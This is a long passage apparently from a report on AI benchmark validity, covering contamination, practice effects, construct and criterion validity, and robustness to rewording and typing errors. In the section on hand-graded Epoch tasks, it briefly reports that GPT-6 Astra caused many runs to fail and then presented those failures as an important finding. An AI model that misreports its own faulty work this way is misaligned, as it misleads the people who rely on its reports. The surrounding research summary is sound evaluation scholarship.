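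On HellaSwag, the newer models had no advantage under the usual scoring, which compares the probabilities of the endings. They were clearly ahead when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the endings as options to choose from, as in MMLU. Memorised HellaSwag items should have helped in both formats, so the newer models' advantage probably came from practice at answering multiple-choice questions rather than from leaks.

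The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. The newer models may have learned more arithmetic from better training data, and the older models may then have learned the same thing from 600,000 problems. Training both groups on the same problems would remove the gap whether or not this explanation is right.

Giving models equal practice also shifted their GSM8K rankings by an average of 7.7 places, far more than paraphrasing did in Xiao and Cheng's study. Paraphrasing removes the benefit of having seen a question's exact words, but not the benefit of having practised thousands of similar questions.

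### Word overlap with ordinary training text

Chung and Kim found that scores also track the ordinary vocabulary of the training text. They trained models with 400 million to 3.4 billion parameters from scratch on different collections of web text and tested them on ten benchmarks. To measure how well a collection's word frequencies matched a benchmark's, they used cross-entropy:

$$H = -\sum_w P_{\text{test}}(w)\,\log_2 P_{\text{train}}(w)$$

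P(w) is the share of all words in the test or the training text that are the word w. If a test used only two words, equally often, and each made up a quarter of the training text, H would be 2. If each made up only a sixteenth, H would be 4. A lower H means a closer match. These are the results for a model with 1.3 billion parameters:

| Training text | HellaSwag: H | HellaSwag: score | ARC-Easy: H | ARC-Easy: score |
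|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (general web text) | 11.04 | 41.3% | 11.65 | 54.6% |
| DCLM (filtered web text) | 11.06 | 40.8% | 11.55 | 63.2% |
| FineWeb-Edu (educational text) | 11.20 | 40.2% | 11.19 | 65.9% |

Training on C4 gave the best scores on HellaSwag and Physical IQA, and training on FineWeb-Edu gave the best scores on school science, as the word match predicted in each case. With only three collections, the rankings by score and by word match would agree by chance one time in six, so agreement on any single benchmark is weak evidence.

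The later version includes a stronger experiment. Chung and Kim kept only the 20% of the DCLM text that best matched seven benchmarks, including HellaSwag and Physical IQA. A model trained on this text scored 4.1 points higher on those benchmarks than one trained on randomly chosen text. Most of that gain, 3.4 points, remained after they removed documents that shared 13-word sequences with the tests. On four other benchmarks, including Social IQA and BoolQ, the two models had similar averages.

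Copied items therefore explain little of this effect. A text about household repairs shares many words with Physical IQA and also teaches something about repairs, so a model that learns from it is doing what its developers intended. But its score is weaker evidence that it can handle unfamiliar situations. Most of these experiments used small models without fine-tuning, and the effect may differ in chatbots.

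### Is practice cheating or learning?

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that has seen three school arithmetic questions with one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to reason through its next question, while the second may only have to complete a familiar pattern. On this view, practice can let a model answer questions meant to test reasoning by an easier method.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues are less concerned about models practising for tests. They compare it to training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. This gave runners an advantage, but the organisers didn't ban it, and it became normal. The researchers likewise propose giving all models the same practice before comparing them. This makes comparisons fairer, but it takes computing power and suitable practice material. It also measures how good a model is after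 practice, and people may use the model without that practice.

Whether practice undermines a score depends on what the score is meant to show. Training a model on thousands of insurance letters is ordinary learning if the model will be used to sort insurance letters. Practice becomes a problem when a developer trains a model on thousands of HellaSwag-style items and presents the score as evidence of common sense. The gains that Spiesberger and colleagues measured mostly stayed within one benchmark, so they support only a narrow claim about what the model had learned.

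### How much of the rise can leaks explain?

Researchers have usually found that leaks raise public models' scores by between zero and about 8 points. Gains of that size can't explain most of the progress on HellaSwag, where the best model at first trailed people by about 48 points, but they could easily explain a lead of two or three points between top models. Practice probably accounts for more of the rise than copied items do, since the 19-point advantage on GSM8K disappeared when models had equal preparation. None of these estimates covers the best models of late 2026 on commonsense or entailment tests.

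Some developers publish their own checks. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on a set of compact models, compares scores before and after removing suspect items and finds differences within 2.5 points on most benchmarks. Outsiders can't repeat such a check without the training data. Erik Arakelyan, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, told Ananya that only releasing the data could prove or disprove contamination. Angulo and colleagues therefore want testers to be able to report a model's contamination status as "unknown".

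Olmo 3's developers tried to remove test items from its training data and evaluated the model on ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues still found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic puzzles in the data for the last stage of training. The model's score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% in that stage, and they attribute the gain largely to the copies. The score had already risen from 18% to 28.4% in the previous stage, where they found no copies. They searched only 1% of the text from the earliest and largest stage. They could check for copies only because the data is public, so similar copies in a closed dataset could go unnoticed by outside researchers.

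## What do commonsense scores predict about other tasks?

A benchmark with shortcuts, leaked items and a faulty answer key could still be useful if the models that score well on it also do well on other tasks. Predicting performance on other tasks is different from measuring common sense, and researchers use separate terms for the two.

### Construct validity and criterion validity

If a school sets arithmetic word problems in English for children who have just started learning the language, a child who is good at arithmetic may fail because the sentences are too hard. The test has low construct validity because its scores partly measure English instead of arithmetic.

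Criterion validity is how well test scores predict an outcome outside the test. For example, an employer can give applicants a typing test and later compare their scores with how fast they type at work. If the best scorers are also the fastest typists at work, the test has high criterion validity.

A measure can predict an outcome well without measuring the ability behind it. Among schoolchildren of all ages, shoe size predicts reading skill because older children have bigger feet and read better, but it wouldn't help find the best reader in a class of nine-year-olds. Similarly, a HellaSwag score might predict other results only because it reflects how capable a model is overall, since larger and newer models do better at almost everything.

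*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two patterns that help distinguish these cases. If several benchmarks measure the same ability, their scores should rise and fall together (convergent validity) and agree less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If four mathematics benchmarks rank models in the same order, that is some evidence that they measure mathematical ability, but if a poetry test gives the same ranking, the four may be measuring general ability.

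### How often benchmark builders check

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews how the builders of language-model benchmarks deal with construct validity. The review started from 46,114 papers presented at six leading conferences up to 2024. A keyword search and a screening by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini left 522, which 29 expert reviewers narrowed to 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

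Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability they meant to measure. But the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. About half the papers (53.4%) gave evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a correct database query. Only 16.0% of the papers gave uncertainty estimates or used statistical tests to compare results.

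These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently read a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that means giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The review also leaves out HellaSwag and Social IQA, which appeared at language-processing conferences in 2019, because it covers those conferences only from 2020.

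Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and apply them to GSM8K, the benchmark of school arithmetic problems:

| Recommendation | What GSM8K's builders did | What the reviewers would add |
|---|---|---|
| Define the ability | Described it as informal reasoning about school arithmetic | Separate the effects of reading and logic |
| Measure only that ability | Gave their own model a calculator | Accept a formula as the answer and let the scoring program evaluate it |
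| Choose representative items | Gave the writers varied prompts and had people check the items | Reworded versions of the questions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Wrote new problems | Nothing |
| Prepare for contamination | Included no marker string | A marker string and a private set of items |
| Use statistics to compare models | Reported several runs and how much they varied | Nothing |
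| Analyse errors | Published no analysis | A classification of the mistakes |
| Justify construct validity | Compared the size and quality of the dataset with earlier ones | An account of how school mathematics relates to logical reasoning |

They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics, and that anyone who uses it as evidence of logical reasoning needs to explain the connection more fully.

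Commonsense tests have particular difficulty measuring a single ability, because reasoning is hard to separate from knowledge. A model that chooses a tin can over a trash bag for making an outdoor pillow in Physical IQA may not know that a trash bag holds air, or it may know this and fail to apply it. Bean and colleagues suggest testing the knowledge separately first, then adjusting the scores for the results.

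The review covers what benchmark builders report, not how well their benchmarks work. A benchmark could meet all eight recommendations and still fail to predict performance on other tasks, while a vaguely defined one might predict it. To find out, researchers would have to test the same models on both the benchmark and other tasks.

### Testing the commonsense benchmarks on other tasks

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) did this for WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQA and Physical IQA, and also tested a revised version of each. GoldenSwag is a filtered version of HellaSwag, and the filtered Social IQA keeps about 1,300 of 2,000 items. WinoWhat and Physical IQA-RUP reword the items of WinoGrande and Physical IQA.

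The researchers ran 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The models came from six families: OPT, Pythia, Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral. As controls, the researchers used parts of three tests that depend little on common sense. BLiMP tests grammar, and GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions. They also used the algebra, logic and college mathematics questions from MMLU-Redux, a version of MMLU.

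The eight other tasks require everyday knowledge that the text doesn't state, but they provide richer context than the benchmarks do. Three test social and emotional reasoning (False Beliefs, SARC7 and CEI), three test working out what speakers mean (Presupposition, Implicature and Indirect Requests), and two test judging events and physical changes (TRIP and TimeDial). In a typical false-belief story, someone puts a book in a drawer and leaves the room, and another person moves it. The reader has to realise that the first person will still look in the drawer.

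Models did not write answers to any of these tests. Gevers and Daelemans compared the probabilities of the options instead, adjusted for length. On four tasks, the same few labels recur in every item, and a model may favour a common label whatever the question is. They corrected for this by subtracting the label's score when "N/A" replaced the question:

$$\text{Score}(y) = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid \text{N/A})$$

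Here x is the question and y is the label.

To compare two tests, they ranked the models on each and calculated the Spearman correlation. With n models and a difference d between a model's two ranks, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's ρ is 1 when two rank orders are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one reverses the other. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on one test and 2, 1, 4, 3 on another, each model's squared rank difference (d²) is 1 and ρ is 0.6.

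### Where the rankings carried over

There were 64 pairs of a commonsense test and another task, so about three would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level. Gevers and Daelemans corrected for multiple comparisons to limit such false results. The fourth column of the table gives the correlations that remained. The last column gives the results of a separate check, in which they used scores from five families to predict those of the sixth.

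| Task | Items | What the model has to judge | Significant positive correlations | Useful prediction for an unseen family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | 192 | What a character wrongly believes | Yes | Yes |
| TRIP | 100 | Whether a series of physical changes makes sense | Yes | Yes |
| SARC7 | 100 | Which type of sarcasm a remark uses | Mainly for accuracy | No |
| Presupposition | 201 | What a sentence takes for granted | No | Yes, but weaker |
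| Implicature | 121 | What a speaker suggests without saying it | No, and several were negative | F1 only |
| Indirect Requests | 64 | Whether a remark is really a request | No | F1 only |
| TimeDial | 60 | Which time expression fits a conversation | No | Yes, for accuracy |
| CEI | 31 | What a speaker feels | No | No |

The clearest transfer was to tasks about false beliefs and physical plausibility. Gevers and Daelemans suggest that these two tasks are closest to the benchmarks in form, since the model picks the option that fits a character's belief or a sequence of physical changes. The tasks about speakers' meaning depend more on subtle context.

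For someone choosing a model, which models rank highest matters most. Gevers and Daelemans compared the three best models on each benchmark with the three best on each task, dividing the number of models on both lists by the number on either. One shared model gives 1/5, or 0.2, and two give 2/4, or 0.5. No benchmark averaged more than 0.25, so a benchmark's three best models usually included about one of the three best on another task. Two random lists would average about 0.08, and HellaSwag averaged only 0.10 when the researchers used accuracy.

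The rest of the benchmark and task rankings were also only loosely related. By accuracy, a model's rank changed by an average of 5.7 to 6.3 places between a benchmark and a task, depending on the benchmark. If the two rankings were unrelated, the average change for 23 models would be about 7.7 places.

### Common sense or general ability?

If commonsense scores correlate with scores on other tasks only because some models are better at everything, the correlations should shrink once researchers account for what makes those models better. Gevers and Daelemans calculated partial correlations, which remove the part of each ranking that model size, model family and the control tests can explain. None of these correlations remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

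The commonsense scores may still add something, because with so many controls and only 23 models, a partial correlation would have to be about 0.5 to be significant even before the correction. Some estimates stayed large, especially the one between HellaSwag and TRIP. But the control tests also predicted some of the tasks, and scores on algebra, logic and college mathematics predicted performance on false beliefs notably well. That fits general ability better than a specific skill in everyday reasoning.

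The predictions for unseen families are more favourable to the benchmarks. R² measures their quality, with 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average score, and negative values for worse ones. When only size and the control tests were used to predict accuracy on false beliefs, R² was about −0.28, and adding commonsense scores raised it to 0.48. For TRIP, adding them raised R² from about 0.04 to 0.45. Commonsense scores therefore carried some information that size and the control tests did not. However, these are the best results from several combinations of benchmarks, and Gevers and Daelemans treat them as descriptive because there were only six families.

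Commonsense scores can also improve predictions when models with higher scores tend to do worse on the task. For Implicature, several significant correlations between commonsense scores and F1 scores were negative. A statistical model can use a negative correlation to predict results just as well as a positive one, so the gain for Implicature in the table may be evidence against transfer.

The benchmarks also had poor discriminant validity. The four originals are supposed to cover different kinds of common sense, yet their rankings of the models correlated at about 0.92 on average. If they measured separate skills, Social IQA should have best predicted performance on social tasks, and HellaSwag and Physical IQA should have best predicted performance on physical ones. Overall, the benchmarks correlated less with tasks of the matching kind than with other tasks, although the event and physical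 tasks partly followed the expected pattern.

### Repaired benchmarks did not predict better

Gevers and Daelemans found no reliable improvement in how well any of the four revised benchmarks predicted accuracy on other tasks. An improvement would be expected if faults in the original benchmarks had been distorting the results. HellaSwag had an average correlation of 0.340 with accuracy on the eight tasks. GoldenSwag, which leaves out about 85% of HellaSwag's items, including thousands with obvious faults, had almost the same average correlation, 0.335.

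The clearest change was a drop in correlation with False Beliefs, from 0.883 for WinoGrande to 0.351 for WinoWhat, its paraphrased version. WinoWhat scores also agreed less with scores on the other commonsense benchmarks. Rewording the sentences may have added noise. Alternatively, WinoGrande's original wording may have rewarded something that capable models have in common, such as familiarity with the text, and this predicted their other scores. In that case, WinoWhat could be a better measure of common sense even though it is a worse predictor of other scores. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

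Gevers and Daelemans want the builders of revised benchmarks to show that their versions have cleaner items and also better predict results outside the benchmark. Checks like theirs are fairly cheap, since running all 23 models cost them $65.

### Old models, small tasks and one way of scoring

The 23 models date from 2022 to 2024, and the largest is much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Nine of them are OPT or Pythia models, which, unlike the other 14, were not trained to follow instructions. A benchmark that only separates these nine older models from the rest will correlate highly with any task that does the same. The best current models all score near the top of these benchmarks, so the differences between their scores are much smaller and less useful for predicting performance on other tasks.

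Some of the tasks are very small because Gevers and Daelemans removed unclear items by hand. CEI has 31 items, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of nearly 18 points either way. No benchmark could predict scores that vary so much by chance, so the missing correlation with CEI is weak evidence that commonsense scores don't predict performance on it. But small samples can't explain the whole pattern, because Presupposition has the most items of any task and none of its positive correlations was significant.

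Scoring by option probabilities treats every model alike, but people read what a model writes, and its written answer may differ from the one it gives the highest probability. The eight tasks are also short tests themselves, which makes them a weaker criterion than what happens when someone acts on a model's advice. A randomized medical study has examined this.

### Hardt's case for rankings

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends a more modest use of benchmarks in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). In an article of the same title, he accepts the usual criticisms, including that researchers fit their models to quirks of the test data and that results transfer poorly to the real world. He argues that benchmarks have still driven progress because they rank models usefully, even when the scores themselves mean little elsewhere.

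The best evidence comes from image recognition. ImageNet, a benchmark on which models classify photographs, was central to progress in the 2010s. Researchers also used CIFAR-10, a much simpler set of tiny pictures from ten classes such as frogs and trucks. Models' accuracies differ between the two, but popular models rank in largely the same order. As a harder test of whether rankings carry over, researchers built ImageNot from messy web data, matching ImageNet's size but otherwise making it as different as they could. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and these ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

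The ImageNot experiment ranked model designs by how well they learned from new data. People who choose a language model usually want to know how a finished model will handle their task without retraining, which ImageNot didn't measure. Hardt also gives reasons why rankings are less reliable for language models. One is that some models have had more training for the test than others. He favours giving every model the same training for the test before comparing them, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did.

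Combining many tasks into one ranking causes another problem, known from voting theory. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks, B beats A on a third, and a benchmark adds up each model's places, with the lowest total winning. A wins with 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 to B's 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. Then two weak models are added, which come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A drops to fourth on that task, which raises its total to 6, and B wins with 5, although neither A nor B has changed. A plain average of scores, such as GLUE's, avoids this particular problem. Hardt argues more generally that the more varied a benchmark's tasks are, the more sensitive its ranking is to irrelevant changes.

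As models become better than the people who grade them, researchers increasingly use other models as judges. These judges tend to favour their own output. Statistical methods can correct for this bias with a few human labels, but when the new model is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) sums up Hardt's view that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed. Gevers and Daelemans's results support his defence of rankings, but only for tests that resemble each other. The four original commonsense benchmarks ranked the models in nearly the same order, much as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet did, but the order changed a great deal on tasks involving sarcasm or indirect requests. Even a stable ranking does not show whether the best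 model is good enough for a particular job, because that depends on absolute performance, which Hardt agrees does not carry over.

### A tie on an index and a gap at work

The best current models can also have similar benchmark scores but perform very differently on other tasks. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then compared them and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work, which staff graded by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task.

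The percentages in *We tried to automate Epoch* are the share of Epoch's requirements for an employee that a model meets. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that only a score of 100% would make it fine to hand over the task. The unmet requirements can be the ones that matter most. In a pilot experiment, the earlier GPT-6 Astra limited response length so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A person would have to notice that mistake before anyone could use the work.

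Hand grading also shows progress. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

Models with quite different strengths can get similar scores on a combined index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Hong and colleagues add that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade. In their results, models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that requires judgement.

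The 17-point gap calls for some caution. The October round of the same project had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and with so few, two or three unusual results can move an average by several points. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored 65% in that round, so models with close index scores don't always differ greatly at work.

Another test of professional work ranked the November pair in the opposite order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although it did badly at software engineering. Epoch's tasks come from one research organisation, where staff plan experiments, write short articles and design graphics, so both rankings could be accurate for the work they cover.

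## What happens when the same question is asked in a different form?

Benchmarks usually ask each question in only one wording, so a score doesn't show how the model would have done with another. A perturbation test changes an item in a controlled way and checks whether the model's answer stays the same or changes as it should. This matters in practice because people phrase the same request in many ways and make typing errors.

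### Changes that keep the answer and changes that alter it

The table shows some common changes to an entailment item. In the original, "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors".

| Change | Altered item | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "A pair of dogs run across a field" | Still entailed |
| Typing error | "Two dogs are running through a fiekd" | Still entailed |
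| Order of options | The list puts "neutral" before "entailed" | Still entailed |
| Meaning | "Two dogs are running through a kitchen" | Contradiction |

Researchers also swap names. If Priya spills the food instead of Alex, the right answer is still that she will want to mop it up. Changes like these reveal models whose answers change with irrelevant details. But a model that answered "entailed" to everything would pass the first three tests in the table, so researchers also need changes that alter the right answer.

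CheckList, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), has three types of test. They tried it on several programs that judge whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. These are results for Google's commercial program at the time:

| Test type | Example | Expected result | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality: simple items for one skill | "I can't say I recommend the food" | Negative | 76.4% |
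| Invariance: a change that shouldn't matter | A traveller thanks an airline for a flight to Dallas instead of Chicago | Same answer | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation: a change with a known effect | "You are lame" added to a complaint | No more positive than before | 34.6% |

The researchers wrote the tests to target suspected weaknesses, so the failure rates aren't error rates for ordinary use. Invariance and directional tests compare two answers from the same program, so an organisation can run them on its own texts without having experts label the texts first.

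### Contrast sets

A contrast set is a test item together with slightly altered versions of it, most of which have a different right answer. For example, "animals are outdoors" is entailed by a sentence about dogs in a field but not by one about dogs in a kitchen. A model that relied on SNLI's clue words "animals" and "outdoors" would answer "entailed" both times and get the second item wrong. Researchers therefore often report the share of contrast sets in which a model answers every item correctly.

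Matt Gardner, Yoav Artzi and colleagues introduced the method in 2020 and applied it to ten existing tests. Experts altered the items, and in many cases they had built the original test. On BoolQ, a RoBERTa model's accuracy fell from 86.1% to 71.1%, and it got every item right in only 59% of the sets. A BERT model's accuracy on film reviews fell from 93.8% to 84.2%. The largest drop was about 26 points, on a reading test that requires arithmetic. People also answered the altered items for four of the tests, and their scores fell less than the models' did. These models are now outdated, but comparing them with people is still good practice because it shows how much of a drop comes from the altered items being harder.

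Removing the right option should also change a model's answer. *Does AI understand common sense?* (Lee, 2024) describes an experiment in which Ke Shen, at the University of Southern California, replaced the correct option in commonsense questions with another wrong one. Shen expected a good model to have similar, low confidence in every option, but the models still clearly preferred one. This is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it seems, because one wrong option can be less wrong than the others. For example, if the choices for making an outdoor pillow were a tin can and a wool sock, most people would pick the sock.

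### WinoWhat: WinoGrande reworded

For *WinoWhat*, researchers in Antwerp reworded WinoGrande's 1,267 validation items so that the blank comes at the end. The trophy sentence, for example, might change from "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because the _ is too large" to "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because of the large size of the _".

Five language models each suggested a rewording for every item. The researchers picked the best one and had to adjust 433 sentences by hand. They removed 82 items because the originals were faulty (ungrammatical, for example) and left another 22 doubtful ones out of the experiments. Three of the researchers then rated 100 of the new sentences, and all three accepted 85.

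All ten models tested, which came from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and OPT families and date from 2022 to 2024, scored 6 to 12 points lower on the reworded items than on the originals. Llama 2 70B scored highest on both versions, with 78% on the originals and 70% on the reworded items. OPT 6.7B fell from 66% to 54%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

To check whether the models had memorised the original items, the researchers then searched the public training data of two other model families. They found no complete copies in Pythia's data, yet the largest Pythia model fell from 63% to 52%. They found 22 items in the data for the first Llama models, mostly quoted in academic papers, but those models did not do significantly better on these items than on the rest. A comparison with only 22 items could easily miss a real effect, but even if the models had memorised all 22, their overall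 scores would have risen by less than one point.

In a second check of the original ten models, the researchers reworded 100 items from WinoGrande's private test split, which the models had probably not seen with answers, and 100 from the original Winograd Schema Challenge, which has many copies online. The table gives the averages of the ten models' published scores.

| Items | Original wording | Reworded | Drop |
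|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, validation split | 68.7% | 59.4% | 9.3 |
| WinoGrande, private test split | 67.9% | 58.5% | 9.4 |
| Winograd Schema Challenge | 81.9% | 58.0% | 23.9 |

The drops on the two WinoGrande splits were almost the same, so leaked validation items are unlikely to explain the main result. Memorisation may explain the much larger drop on the Winograd schemas. Once the questions were reworded, the models did no better on those famous items than on the others.

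The researchers suggest that WinoGrande overstates the models' reasoning, but they acknowledge that scores may also have dropped because they changed the scoring method along with the sentences. The usual method fills the blank with each option and compares the probabilities of the words that follow, such as "is too large". In the new version nothing follows the blank, so they compared the probabilities of the options themselves, "trophy" and "suitcase". A model may then give an option a higher probability simply because it is a more common word. The researchers plan to separate the two possible causes by rewording the items without moving the blank to the end. Until someone does this, the drop is weak evidence that a change of wording alone lowers the models' scores. Gevers and Daelemans found that the rewording did not make the test a better predictor of performance on other tasks.

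### Typing errors and option order in newer models

Two 2026 studies tested models from major AI companies, though both companies have since released stronger ones. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU and ARC. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and asked both models for only the letter of the answer. The figures are average drops across the six tests, in percentage points.

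| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered words, such as typing errors, split words or extra spaces | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added text, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 |

Each figure is the drop for the most harmful change in its group, which makes the models look somewhat more fragile than they are. Scores vary a little by chance, so the worst of several altered versions will usually score below the original even if none of the changes matters. The smallest drops in the table could easily be due to this chance variation.

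Altering the words in a question lowers scores more, but these alterations are also larger. By default, each word has a 50% chance of getting a typing error, which is far more than most people make. Even so, typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by only about 2%. Step-by-step reasoning made the model more accurate, but three of the most harmful word changes still lowered its score by an average of 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 without it.

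Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, made fewer errors but found larger drops. They altered one letter in 10% of the words, either by replacing it with a neighbouring key or by swapping it with the next letter. They tested GPT-5.4 on 100 items from each of four benchmarks, with reasoning off and on. These are its scores for the wrong-key errors:

| Test | Reasoning off: original | Reasoning off: with errors | Reasoning on: original | Reasoning on: with errors |
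|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 88% | 77% | 89% | 70% |
| Physical IQA | 95% | 79% | 91% | 83% |
| HellaSwag | 83% | 77% | 86% | 63% |
| GSM8K | 97% | 93% | 96% | 87% |

The average drop from wrong-key errors was 9.3 points with reasoning off and 14.7 with it on. Swapped letters did less harm, with average drops of 5.0 and 8.7 points. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the model more sensitive to typing errors. With only 400 items in all, a difference of about five points between the two settings could be due to chance, so the result needs a larger test. The overall loss from wrong-key errors is too large to be due to chance.

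Typing errors lower accuracy more than their size suggests, partly because they change how text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A familiar word is often a single token, while a misspelled one breaks into several unusual pieces. Filler words such as "um" make the text longer but leave the other tokens intact, and Zhu and colleagues found that they barely changed the scores of four smaller models. The number of broken words doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy, though. In one comparison using Llama 3.1 8B, wrong keys and swapped letters broke up words to the same extent, but accuracy fell by five points with wrong keys and by only one with swapped letters.

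The location of the errors also affects accuracy. Zhu and colleagues took mathematics problems that contained an irrelevant sentence and put errors either in that sentence or in the part needed for the solution. Accuracy fell by 21 points when the errors were in the needed part and by 2.5 points, which could be chance, when they were in the irrelevant sentence.

Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question can disrupt a model's answers more than rewording the question. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compares the effects of different changes on four models across six datasets. Average consistency was between 0.91 and 0.94 for paraphrases, spelling errors, substituted words and logically equivalent questions, but only 0.41 when the options were reordered. Consistency under reordering was only 0.49 even on the objective questions, so the problem isn't limited to questions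 about values and opinions, on which a model may have no settled answer. This weakness matters less when people ask a question in their own words and give no options.

### When the change itself is unfair

A drop in score counts against a model only if the altered item still has the same right answer and a careful reader could still find it. If a typing error turns 48 into 84 in an arithmetic problem, a model that solves the new problem correctly is marked wrong. Zhu and colleagues did not exclude such errors when they tested the effect of letter swaps on GSM8K problems that four small models had solved in their original form. The models got 77% of the problems wrong when an error affected a number, compared with 33% when it did not. Zhu and colleagues note that a mistyped number is still a valid number, so neither a model nor a spelling checker can recover the original. Some of the measured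 loss on arithmetic is therefore not a failure of the models. The 33% error rate is better evidence of a weakness, at least in small models.

Romanou and colleagues did more to prevent this. They kept typing errors out of equations and then checked whether the altered questions could still be answered. They had GPT-5 compare 2,400 pairs of original and altered questions from the riskiest kinds of change, and it flagged five in which the alteration had removed crucial information. Their figure of 99.8% preserved comes from this check.

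That figure is probably too favourable. Three experts also judged a sample of pairs, and they agreed with GPT-5 94% of the time. If GPT-5 found almost no faults in that sample either, most of the disagreements must be over questions that only the experts considered damaged. The share of damaged questions could then be close to 6%, about as large as the drop for Claude Opus 4.5. The judges also saw the original question next to the altered one, while the models saw only the altered one, so garbled words were much harder for them to work out.

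Rewording a sentence can make it unnatural even if its meaning stays the same. Moving the blank to the end in WinoWhat produced many sentences of the type "it was the trophy that...", and the researchers admit that some sound less natural than the originals. They argue that a robust model should still handle them because the task is the same. That argument is reasonable for testing whether a model depends on familiar phrasing, but less convincing for predicting how it will handle ordinary text, which contains few such sentences.

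Rewording can also make a test easier. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o to write their paraphrases, and they suggest that it may have turned awkward questions into the standard language that models handle best. Small drops in scores on such paraphrases are therefore weak evidence that a model can cope with the ways real people write.

The best check is to have people answer the altered items without seeing the originals, much as Gardner and colleagues did for some contrast sets. If people's scores fall as far as the model's, the problem is probably the alteration rather than the model. Alterations are also more informative for a particular use if they copy the errors that occur there. A clinic, for example, could test with abbreviations and misspellings from its own notes instead of random characters.

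### The case that consistency comes with mastery

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that models become consistent on a task once they have mastered it. In their view, earlier studies made models look fragile because they used hard tasks. A question that is easy for a model should be easy in any wording. If so, researchers do not need to work on consistency separately, because it will improve as scores do.

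They tested nine open-weight models on 100 items from each of six datasets, including BoolQ and MMLU. The datasets ranged from film reviews, where the model decides whether the writer liked the film, to graduate-level science. Each model answered every item in 24 forms, for 129,600 answers in total. The forms combined two phrasings of the prompt, two or four solved examples, three levels of random noise, and two temperatures (a setting that controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words). The prompt had either no noise, its spaces replaced (with tabs, for example), or random characters added at the beginning and end.

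Their consistency measure is strict. An item counts only if the model gives the same answer to all of its forms:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i$$

Here N is the number of items, and cᵢ is 1 if all the answers to item i agree and 0 otherwise. The calculation does not depend on whether the answers are correct.

Consistency rose with accuracy, which explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency across all the models and datasets. On film reviews, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and 81% to 94% consistent. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues calculate that chance alone would have produced consistency of only 33% to 54%.

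An existing benchmark of questions about tables showed a similar pattern, where consistency and performance correlated at 0.91 across datasets. Models from different companies with similar scores also tended to be similarly consistent. On a set of financial questions, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash both scored 43%, with consistency scores of 56% and 57%.

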